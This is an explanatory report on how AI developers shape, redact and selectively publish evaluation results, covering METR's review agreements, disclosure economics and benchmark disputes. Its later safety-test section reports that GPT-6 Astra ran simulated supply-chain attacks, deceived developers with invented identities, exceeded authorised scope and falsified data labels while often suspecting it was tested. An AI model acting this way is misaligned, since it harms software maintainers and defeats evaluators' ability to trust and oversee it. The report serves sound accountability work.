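Anthropic had the same veto over METR's next review, published in May 2026, and redacted nothing. METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR accepted the claim, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the model's months of public use. Although Anthropic did not block this criticism, METR wants future reviews to allow only redactions, without a general veto.

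### The Frontier Risk Report

The four companies that participated in METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 approved which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, but had no right to approve the public report itself. METR wrote in its announcement, reposted in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, that the companies "had no editorial control". METR sent them a draft as notice a week before the planned publication date. In response to their comments, it made minor edits for accuracy and added some information.

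The companies could still influence the report in other ways. According to METR, any of them could have withdrawn before approving the release of its information, and readers would not have known that it had taken part. A company could also have non-public facts about itself removed or made anonymous. METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the removal highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits that this judgment was subjective. Some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

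METR also chose to leave out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It says it did this partly because it needs good working relationships with them. The companies did not need editorial control to have this influence, and it would not show up in any contract term about redactions. METR stands by its conclusions, but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

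### Redaction without a veto

noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that OpenAI had a similar right to redact non-public information from METR's August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that METR said it knew of no important redactions beyond those noted in the text. METR did not see OpenAI's own report before publication.

Two METR reports on Anthropic, both published on 5 November 2026, tested this kind of agreement much more severely. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most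 informative.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI. Readers can see these figures but cannot check much of the reasoning behind them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi particularly regretted the loss of METR's analysis of what might slow progress. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the public has to trust METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

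The other report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered part of Anthropic's August risk report under the same terms. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The published review included this second finding even though it was awkward for Anthropic.

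### The arrangements compared

The table also includes METR's tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* marks as having no company involvement. Only three of the 15 model evaluations listed there have that label.

| Arrangement | Who or what sets the scope | Who sees the draft first | What the company may remove | Whether readers can learn of removals |
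|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own system card | The company | The company | Anything | Only if the company tells them |
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, 2025 | OpenAI supplies the model and the tester chooses its methods | OpenAI | Anything, by refusing written approval | The excerpts give the tester no right to disclose removals |
| METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report, October 2025 | Anthropic's report | Anthropic | Confidential information, by informal understanding | METR said that Anthropic made no changes |
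| METR's reviews of Anthropic, March and May 2026 | Anthropic's reports | Anthropic | Sensitive information, or the whole review by veto | Yes |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | METR designed the process | Each company saw its private report, then a public draft a week ahead | Non-public information about itself | METR noted only highly relevant removals, and companies could withdraw silently |
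| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR, within the access OpenAI gave | OpenAI's communications and legal teams | Confidential information by informal understanding, but legally also conclusions that rested on it | METR described the review and said its conclusions had not changed |
| METR on the Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | A fixed period around the attack | OpenAI | Non-public information | Yes, if important to METR's conclusions |
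| METR's two reports on Anthropic, November 2026 | The pace of AI research at Anthropic, and part of its risk report | Anthropic | Non-public information | Yes, including whether findings depended on them |
| METR on DeepSeek and Qwen models, 2025 | METR | Nobody at the developer | Nothing | Does not apply |

### Whether developers need a veto

Developers have good reasons to read a draft. An evaluator with access to private data may unknowingly reveal a trade secret, publish details that would help someone misuse a model, or get a fact wrong. But a company can deal with most of these problems without the power to block a report.

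Removing the passage that contains a trade secret is usually enough to protect it, but a finding that itself reveals the secret is harder to handle. One criticism in METR's March 2026 review came close to this because it hinted at how Anthropic had trained its new model, but rewording it solved the problem. In November, METR published its conclusions about the pace of research without most of the evidence. This was far less satisfactory, but the public still learned more than if the report had been blocked.

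Dangerous details call for much the same treatment. A biology report can state that a model helped with a risky procedure without describing the procedure. If an evaluator finds a security flaw that attackers could exploit at once, the developer may need time to fix it before publication, but a short delay with a fixed end date would be enough. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the November redactions covered commercially sensitive material that might also show other developers how to speed up, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

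Outsiders cannot easily assess this argument, because the same redactions protect both the public and Anthropic's lead over its rivals. McCandlish may well be right about the danger, but he was defending the removal of evidence and also said that METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions.

Correcting factual errors requires even less control. The developer can point them out and supply evidence, and the evaluator can decide whether to change the text. METR dropped or downgraded several criticisms of Anthropic after receiving more information privately. The Frontier Risk Report's one-week notice allowed for corrections without requiring approval. If the two sides still disagree, the company can publish a reply and let readers judge, whereas a veto would settle the argument in favour of the company whose model is under test.

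A more practical argument for a veto is that companies might not let evaluators in without one. METR accepted vetoes while it was trying out these arrangements with developers, and a weak agreement that produces a report may be better than no agreement. But four companies took part in the Frontier Risk Report without the right to approve it, although the option to leave silently probably made that easier. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic has since given up its veto over METR's embedded team, which has far more access than an ordinary outside tester. This suggests that companies can protect secrets without a veto, since the need for one would be greatest when evaluators have that much access.

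A company's right to redact can still be too broad. Nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public, so a company that may remove any non-public information can remove embarrassing facts as well as trade secrets. Narrower grounds for redaction would help, such as SecureBio's rule that a developer may not redact a result merely because it is unfavourable. But someone who has seen the redacted material must also be able to tell readers whether those grounds apply.

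In March 2026, METR reviewed five redactions that Anthropic had made to its own sabotage report. For each one, it checked the scope, whether the stated reason was sound, whether the company's interest outweighed the public's, and whether the missing text mattered to any disagreement between METR and Anthropic. Anthropic had labelled four of the redacted passages as intellectual property. METR reported that one of these four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It found all five redactions broadly reasonable, but thought that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one of them with little downside.

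## How choosing tests and withholding results distorts what readers learn

A company can mislead readers even if it never edits anyone's report and every number it publishes is true. It can design a test to favor the result it wants, run the test several times and publish the score it likes best, or withhold the results of a test that went badly.

### Choices that move a score

Whoever controls a test can push the score up or down, and the direction that benefits a company depends on what the test measures. A high score on a usefulness benchmark, such as a set of programming tasks, helps sell the model. But on a dangerous-capability test, a low score is more convenient because it lets the company release the model without expensive safeguards.

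| Choice | What raises a usefulness score | What lowers a danger score |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | Tasks like those in the model's training | Tasks much harder than a real attacker would face |
| Harness | Tools and instructions tuned to the model | A generic harness with few tools |
| Budget | Plenty of time and tokens for each task | A tight limit |
| Checkpoint | The strongest version | An early version, or one trained to refuse |
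| Number of attempts | Any success in several attempts counts | Only the first attempt counts |
| Scoring rule | Partial credit | Credit only for complete success |
| Comparison model | An older or weaker rival | A recent model that is nearly as dangerous |

The number of attempts a tester allows can greatly change the reported success rate. Suppose a model breaks into a test system on 10% of its attempts. A tester who allows one attempt reports 10%, while a tester who allows ten and counts any success reports about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰, if the attempts are independent). The higher figure is the better guide to the danger, because a hacker can try again. For a customer who needs code that works the first time, the single-attempt rate is the better guide. A company that wants to look good would report the single-attempt rate for hacking and the ten-attempt rate for coding.

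Changing the harness can matter just as much. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning benchmark, scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed more than twentyfold depending on how the scoring rule counted cheating.

The choice of comparison model is easy to overlook because it doesn't change the score. If each of five releases scores 4 points higher than the last on a biology test, the company can truthfully say each time that the new model is only slightly more capable than the one already on sale. But the fifth release scores 20 points higher than the model that preceded the first.

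A company can defend most of these choices. A tight testing budget saves money, and a model version trained to refuse may be the one the public will use. But readers cannot tell from the score alone whether the company had a good reason or just liked the result.

Low danger scores deserve extra suspicion because honest mistakes usually push scores down too. A broken tool or a badly worded instruction can make a capable model fail, but it seldom makes an incapable model succeed. Suppose one test in five has a fault that lowers the model's score by 10 points. If staff investigate every disappointing usefulness score and fix the faults, but accept reassuring danger scores without checking them, the usefulness scores will be correct and the danger scores will be 2 points too low on average, even though nobody meant to deceive anyone.

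### Publishing the best of several runs

Suppose a model's true score on a benchmark is 70, and chance moves the score on each run up or down with a standard deviation of 3 points. Single runs will average 70. If the company runs the test twice and publishes the higher score, that score will tend to be too high.

If a company runs a test several times and reports only the highest score, that score will on average be above the true value. For independent scores from a normal distribution (the bell curve), the higher of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the true value, the best of five 1.16, and the best of ten 1.54. With a standard deviation of 3 points, these come to 1.7, 3.5 and 4.6 points. If the true score is 70, the company would therefore report about 74.6 for its best run out of ten. On a danger test it could publish the lowest of ten instead, which would average 65.4.

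An error of this size can easily decide a comparison. If two models are equally good, but one company reports the best of ten runs and the other reports its only run, the first company comes out ahead 10 times in 11. Each of the 11 runs is equally likely to score highest, and ten of them belong to the first company. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised large developers for a similar practice on a public chatbot ranking.

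The average of the ten runs would be a much better estimate, typically off by only about 1 point. A reader who knew that the company had picked the best of ten could also correct the published score by subtracting 4.6 points. The score misleads readers because they don't know about the other nine runs.

When a company tests ten checkpoints, picking the best result can be reasonable because some checkpoints may really be better than others. If real differences account for half the variance in their scores, about 2.3 of the winner's extra 4.6 points are real and the rest are luck. It makes sense for the company to release that checkpoint, but it should test it again and publish the new score.

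### When silence counts as bad news

Economists have an argument for why a seller might publish even its bad results. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller who knows how many apples, from 0 to 100, are in each box it sells. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If it promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If it promises nothing, the buyer assumes that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to disclose the true number, even if it has no competitors.

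Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, works through the argument step by step using students' grades. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only students with at least 3.8 reveal theirs. Employers would then guess 2.9 for everyone else, so a student with 3.5 would gain by revealing it. Once everyone above 2.9 has done so, the guess for the rest falls to 2.45, and more of them reveal their averages. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only students with the lowest averages have nothing to gain by revealing them.

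*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. If the buyer can detect that the salesman has withheld something, the buyer assumes the worst, so the salesman reveals everything. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the results. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the weakest of those reported. A launch announcement that shows five benchmark scores out of thirty is similar. A careful reader should assume that the other 25 were no better than the weakest of the five, but can do so only if they know about the other 25.

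In Grossman's model, a law against lying is enough, and a law that forces sellers to disclose would add nothing. This holds only if everyone knows that the seller has the information, buyers can check it at no cost, and buyers draw the right conclusion from a seller's silence. AI test results meet these conditions poorly, partly because repeating a hard test can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

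Silence also looks less suspicious if publishing hurts the company, for instance by helping its rivals. Suppose safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a company loses c on the same scale by publishing. If it withholds scores below some level t, readers will guess that an unpublished score is t/2. A company scoring exactly t gets t − c by publishing and t/2 by staying silent, which are equal when t = 2c. If c is 0.1, companies withhold the bottom fifth of scores. *Communication games between managers and market* (Jiang, 2025) connects this model with research on whether stronger competition leads firms to disclose less.

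This fits Anthropic's November 2026 redactions fairly well, because readers knew the evidence existed and publishing it might have helped rivals. But many safety results contain no trade secrets, and companies may withhold those too.

### When readers cannot tell whether a result exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers would withhold information that rivals could not use against the firm. One answer is that investors may not know whether the managers have any information, so a company with bad news can keep quiet and look like a company with no news. Milgrom had mentioned a similar possibility but did not explore it.

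A simple example shows how much a company can hide. Safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning a safer model. The company has a test result with probability p. It cannot fake a score or prove that it has none, and it wants its model to look as safe as possible.

Let t be readers' estimate of a model's safety score when the company publishes no score. A company will publish a score above t and withhold one below it.

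Readers meet silence for two reasons. With probability 1 − p the company has no result, and models in this group average 1/2. With probability pt the company has a result below t, and these average t/2. The readers' estimate is the average of the two groups, weighted by their probabilities:

t = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + pt × t/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

Multiplying both sides by the denominator and then by 2, and collecting the terms, gives

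pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0

The quadratic formula has one positive solution:

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

At p = 0.75, the square root of 0.25 is 0.5, so t = (0.5 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 1/3. A quarter of companies have no result, and a third of the remaining 75% (another quarter of the total) withhold theirs, so half of all companies publish no result.

| Chance that the company holds a result (p) | It withholds scores below (t) | How often readers meet silence | Share of silences that hide a result |
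|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Readers in this model know that some silent companies are hiding low scores, and their estimates are right on average. But at p = 0.75, they cannot tell a withheld score of 0.05 from one of 0.30. They also rate an honest company's AI model at 0.33 if the company never ran the test, although such models average 0.5. This matters for safety because readers cannot tell which of the silent companies' models are the most dangerous.

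### Making the existence of tests public

As p rises, companies withhold less, and if readers knew for certain that a company held a result, the cut-off t would fall to zero. This works even if readers cannot see the score. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* describes a similar effect in a model where investors sometimes learn whether a firm has received information. The more likely they are to learn this, the lower the cut-off for withholding.

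A company could therefore help readers by listing all the tests it ran, including those whose results it keeps private. When Google mentioned tests of Gemini 3 Pro without giving the results, readers could at least tell that something was missing. A standard template has a similar effect because readers can see which lines are blank. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a template for model cards, short documents that describe a model, partly to make selective disclosure harder.

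Companies have made only limited commitments to disclose evaluation results or let outsiders report them freely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated the written safety policies of 12 developers. For transparency about evaluation results, Anthropic scored 77%, OpenAI 64% and Google DeepMind 43%, with a low of 0% among the 12. All 12 scored 0% for committing to let outsiders write their own reports independently and without suppression. These scores measure written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice.

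A list of completed tests could also discourage testing. In Dye's model with p = 0.75, a company that runs a test can expect an average rating of 0.56 from readers, because it publishes any score above 1/3 and otherwise looks the same as a company that has no result. A company without a result is rated 0.33. If readers always knew who had tested, both could expect 0.5, and a company that cared only about its image would skip the test to save money. Real companies also test to find problems they can fix, so the effect would probably be weaker. The risk is still a good reason to agree in advance which tests readers should expect, so that skipping one also hurts a company's image. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) presents a simulation that could include a rule exposing developers' internal results, but it does not work through that case.

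### Tests and certificates that reveal little

A company that discloses every test result can still sell unsafe models if it also designs the test. Suppose 40% of models are safe, and customers buy a model only if they are at least 80% sure it is safe. With a perfect test, only the safe 40% pass and sell. If the company instead designs a test that passes every safe model and one in six unsafe ones, half of all models pass, and 80% of those are safe, which is just enough for customers to buy them. Customers know exactly how the test works and see every result, yet the company sells a quarter more models than it would with the perfect test, and all the additional ones are unsafe.

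Shishkin (2022), in *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure*, combines this freedom with the one in Dye's model. In Shishkin's model, someone who wants approval for a project designs a test of its quality, but the test only sometimes produces evidence, so they can pretend to have none. If the test produces evidence rarely enough, they choose one that reveals only whether the quality is above or below a threshold. An AI company that reports only that its model stayed below a danger threshold gives readers this kind of result. The company may have a good reason, since its safeguards depend on the threshold, but readers cannot tell whether the model was far below it or just below it.

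An outside certifier paid by the seller may be no more informative than the seller. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a certifier with no competitors that chooses how much to reveal about sellers' products. In many cases, the certifier earns most by revealing only whether a product meets a minimal standard.

For example, suppose product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each seller knows the quality of its own product. The certifier gives every paying seller the same certificate, and buyers assume that a product without one is worthless. Certified products sell for 0.5, their average quality, so every seller will pay nearly 0.5 to avoid looking worthless. The certifier collects almost 0.5 per seller and tells buyers nothing new. If it revealed exact quality for a flat fee, its most profitable fee would be 0.25. Only the better half of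 sellers would pay, so it would earn an average of 0.125 across all sellers, about a quarter as much.

*On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that a certifier that can charge more for better certificates can reveal everything and still earn the maximum. A certifier that charges a flat fee can earn that much only by making its results vague enough that weak sellers will pay as much as strong ones. Regulators have favoured flat fees for credit ratings because a fee that rises with the rating gives agencies a reason to inflate ratings. OpenAI's policy of never making payment depend on results gives evaluators less reason to flatter the company, but on this theory a profit-seeking evaluator might still prefer to report vague results.

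Harbaugh and Rasmusen note in *Coarse Grades* that pass/fail certifiers in other industries, such as Underwriters Laboratory, typically keep exact results confidential. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses an even vaguer form of disclosure for AI companies, in which the public learns that a review took place but not what the evaluators found. By Grossman's reasoning, readers who know about a review should be suspicious if its findings never appear. But readers can infer nothing from missing findings if companies agreed beforehand never to publish any, good or bad.

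Lizzeri's model only partly fits AI companies, because his sellers already know the quality of their products, while an AI company may learn from the test how dangerous its model is. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2022) starts with a seller who does not know the quality, but its conclusion is hardly more encouraging. The certifier earns most when only some sellers get a result, so sellers with bad results can withhold them and pass for sellers who have none, as in Dye's model.

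METR takes no fee for its assessments, so a model of a profit-seeking certifier does not describe it well. Lizzeri also found that competition among certifiers can lead to full revelation. Letting the seller pay also has an advantage. Stahl and Strausz (2017) point out that when a seller could have bought a certificate and did not, buyers can suspect that it has something to hide. If buyers are the ones who commission the test, they learn nothing from its absence.

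### Where the models fit AI companies badly

All these disclosure models treat a published score as reliable, but real test scores are noisy. A company with a bad score can run the test again and, if the second score is better, publish that one without considering itself dishonest. Dye's model misses this because the company in it has only one result to publish or hide. Noise also gives companies an innocent reason to withhold a result, because some tests really are broken.

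The models also assume that readers will be sceptical enough when information is withheld. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which a sender could reveal or withhold private information. Senders mostly revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) describes a similar pattern in voluntary food labelling, where makers of good products disclose and makers of bad ones often do not.

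Trusting readers make withholding more attractive. If readers assumed that every silent company had an average model, companies would hide every score below 0.5. At p = 0.75, silent companies' models would average 0.35, so readers would overrate them by 0.15. A few journalists or rival companies can prevent this by noticing a missing test and telling everyone else.

Reputation gives companies a reason to disclose bad results. Grossman deliberately left out repeat dealings to make concealment as likely as possible to succeed, but AI companies sell one model after another to many of the same customers. Smith notes that company managers disclose bad news more often than the standard models can explain, and suggests that they may want a reputation for openness or fear lawsuits. These motives may help explain why OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its Critical level. But readers can punish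 a company only for concealment they eventually discover, so a company may earn a reputation for openness while keeping its worst results private.

Employees could expose a company that withholds results, although confidentiality agreements make this risky for them. Suppose that in Dye's model, with p = 0.75, one withheld score in ten leaks, and readers then judge the company by its true score minus a penalty for hiding it. If the penalty is 0.2, the cut-off below which the company withholds its score hardly moves, from 0.33 to 0.32. With a penalty of 1, the full length of the scale, it falls to 0.24. A higher chance of leaks can lower the cut-off more than a harsh penalty does. If half of withheld scores leaked, the cut-off would fall to 0.21 even with the smaller penalty.

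## What published safety and capability results show

If AI companies slant their results, they should report better scores than outsiders do for the same model, and they should leave out bad results more often than good ones. There are examples of both. But two scores can also differ because the testers set up the test differently or because one of them made a mistake, and published reports often give too little detail to tell which explanation is right.

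### Company scores and outside scores

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3, its new reasoning model, had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research group that built the benchmark, tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. The gap looked worse because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed this funding only on the day of OpenAI's announcement.

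Most of the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch's scores for o3 probably came from differences in how they tested it. OpenAI tested a pre-release version and let it use far more computing on each problem, while Epoch used a newer and larger set of problems. OpenAI's chart also included a lower score, close to Epoch's, but its announcement led with the higher score, which came from a configuration that customers never got. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and it had promised Epoch that it would not.

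Meta did something similar on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), a public website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2 million of these votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that the site let a few companies test many variants privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 variants in one month before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. If all 27 had been equally good, the highest score would overstate the model's quality by about two standard deviations of random error on average, though part of the real winner's lead was probably genuine.

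Meta also promoted an experimental version tuned for conversation, rather than the model it released. The experimental version ranked second on the leaderboard, while the public version later ranked 32nd. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later said that the company had fudged its Llama 4 results. This is a clear case of bias, and the outside leaderboard did not prevent it, because its rules let companies choose which scores to show.

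Access to the site's data may have distorted scores further. A company can use this data to train its models on the kinds of questions the site's users ask, and Google and OpenAI each received roughly a fifth of it. When Singh and colleagues increased the site's data from zero to 70% of a model's training data, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and began the study after noticing that users saw its model less often than rivals' models. LMArena disputed the paper and argued that private testing helps developers find the version users prefer. That is a good reason to test variants privately, but not to keep the losing scores secret.

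### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. Its creator, ARC Prize, ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses in September 2026 and published both results, so the dispute is about which score OpenAI should have quoted. ARC Prize's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

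Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard run. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter.

Before Astra's launch, OpenAI had argued for these settings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). The company complained that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. On the benchmark's public tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% in that harness and 38.3% with the two settings on. OpenAI uses the same settings in its own products, and other developers can switch them on. The 99.9% is therefore a reasonable estimate of what a customer could get from Astra on these puzzles.

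The comparison with other models is much harder to defend. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Sol and Opus 5 were scored with the Standard harness, and a footnote disclosed that Astra had used a different one. But OpenAI knew from its own work in July that this change of harness had nearly tripled Sol's score on the public tasks, and it still published Sol's score from the Standard harness.

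Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, says Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its harness. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but it suggests that Astra's lead over Opus 5 might disappear if each model had a harness that suited it.

| Model | Standard harness | OpenAI's launch table | Best score in a richer harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
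| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 7.8% | 38.3%, on the easier public tasks |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 30.2% | 99.95%, according to Strands Agents |

In the Standard harness, Astra leads Opus 5 by 32.5 points, less than half the lead in OpenAI's table, and leads Sol by 55 points. OpenAI could have shown a large improvement without mixing harnesses. The mixed comparison spread widely, and The Next Web admits that its launch coverage repeated that comparison without the caveat.

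OpenAI also reported each model's best score at any effort level. This made little difference for Astra, whose six Provider Adapter scores all fell between 96.7% and 99.9%. But a draft sent to journalists before the launch gave the score as 98.6%, which is ARC Prize's result for Astra at maximum effort. OpenAI apparently switched to the highest of the six scores before publication.

Other numbers changed after the post went up. Emily Forlini of Fortune compared archived copies and found that five had changed. Astra's rate on a hallucination test, where lower is better, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The FrontierMath score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, then settled at 83%. The changes The Next Web describes are mixed, though it says the pattern mostly favoured Astra. Two of Anthropic's scores on a health benchmark went up, and so did Sol's score on a hacking benchmark,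 which made Astra's improvement over Sol look smaller.

These changes are better evidence of haste than of bias. An engineer at the data company Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because the model checkpoint, test harness and grading are still changing. He suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published figure. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more critical and called the practice "benchmaxxing", which means re-running tests under different conditions until the score improves. They also found that OpenAI's system card did not give the number of questions in its hallucination test.

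Companies also run the same benchmark differently, without any sign of bad faith. OpenAI has reported results for SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, on 477 of its 500 tasks, while Anthropic has used all 500 since Claude 4. A model that solves 80% of the 477 could score anywhere from 76.3% to 80.9% on the full set, depending on the missing 23. Anthropic has also changed its number of trials, averaging results over 25 for Claude Opus 4.6 and five for the later Opus 4.7. These differences don't necessarily favour either company, but they make a lead of two or three points between them mean little.

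### A safety test with the opposite ranking

OpenAI and UK AISI both tested whether Astra and Sol would attack systems they had no permission to access, and ranked the two in opposite orders.

OpenAI designed its test after the Hugging Face break-in. The test gave each model a difficult or impossible hacking task, with a tempting target outside the permitted scope. Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48.2% of cases, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI put this result near the top of the launch post and called Astra its most aligned model.

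UK AISI placed the models in simulated hacking challenges in which they seemed to have been given internet access by accident. It watched for supply-chain attacks, where an attacker plants malicious code in software other people rely on. On 28 September it reported that Astra had completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

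Both results can be right, because a model may have learned not to misbehave in one kind of situation and still misbehave in another. OpenAI's test resembled a well-known failure, which makes it more likely that the company had trained the model against something similar. On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which tests it had constructed after training and how this test related to training and to the Hugging Face incident. It also added that finding no failures in its tests did not establish that Astra was reliable across settings.

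AISI's results also depend on the set-up. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports earlier AISI results that OpenAI included in its system card. Astra pursued these attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they banned it. On a selected set of tasks, Astra tried to ask permission in 81% of cases, but in 27% it went ahead after getting only automated replies.

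Astra also often suspected that its environment was a simulation. If it attacked only because it believed nothing was real, the results would be weaker evidence of how it behaves in real systems. AISI gave this as the main limitation, but noted that other models had mistaken real systems for simulations before taking unauthorised actions. AISI had also switched off OpenAI's standard safeguards, which are designed to block such attacks.

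Apollo Research's results agreed more closely with OpenAI's. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Astra's outputs expressed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on its reasoning effort, and Apollo had only three days for testing. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment.

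AISI's ranking shows that OpenAI chose its evidence selectively, but it does not prove that OpenAI rigged its own test. The launch post included the 0% figure and left out AISI's findings, even though the system card published the same day described them. A customer who read only the post would not have learned that outsiders had seen Astra attack simulated open-source projects.

### What companies leave out

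*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of what companies omit, found that developers report on social impacts in much less detail than outside evaluators do. The study examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It scored each on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data. A score of 0 meant the topic was missing, 1 meant a vague mention, 2 meant concrete results with little explanation, and 3 meant enough detail to understand the test. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

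The gap is real, but the averages exaggerate it. The researchers found outside work by searching for papers on each topic, so nearly every paper they found covered it. They scored each developer's report on all seven topics, whether or not it mentioned them. A developer that covered two topics as thoroughly as the average outside paper and ignored the other five would score 0.75, almost exactly the developers' average. The study is therefore stronger evidence that developers omit topics than that they cover them badly. It also measures only how detailed a report is, so a detailed report of a poor test could get the top score.

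Comparing a single company's reports over time avoids this problem. Meta reported on bias in detail for its models up to Llama 2, but only vaguely for its latest. Across all developers, the average score for reporting environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. The first figure covers only four models, but the companies evidently knew how to report these costs, so a lack of methods cannot explain why they stopped. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from companies and nonprofits that develop models. One said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies would rather report nothing than look bad. Another said evaluations often ran only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

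This is direct evidence of the motive, though from a handful of anonymous people. Other gaps have more innocent causes. Several interviewees said there were few good ways to measure most social impacts, and that smaller developers lacked the staff. Developers also covered sensitive content, such as hate speech, better than most other topics, even though bad results could embarrass them. One interviewee said companies watch toxicity because it threatens their reputation. The study excluded work by UK AISI, METR and Apollo because it concerned other risks, so its numbers can't be applied to tests for biological weapons or hacking.

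In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found that most companies reported test results for those dangers from either before or after they added safeguards, although readers needed both. Anthropic reported only tests from before for Claude 3 and 3.5, and Google reported only tests from after for Gemini 1.5. OpenAI reported both for o1. DeepSeek reported no safety tests for its R1 model.

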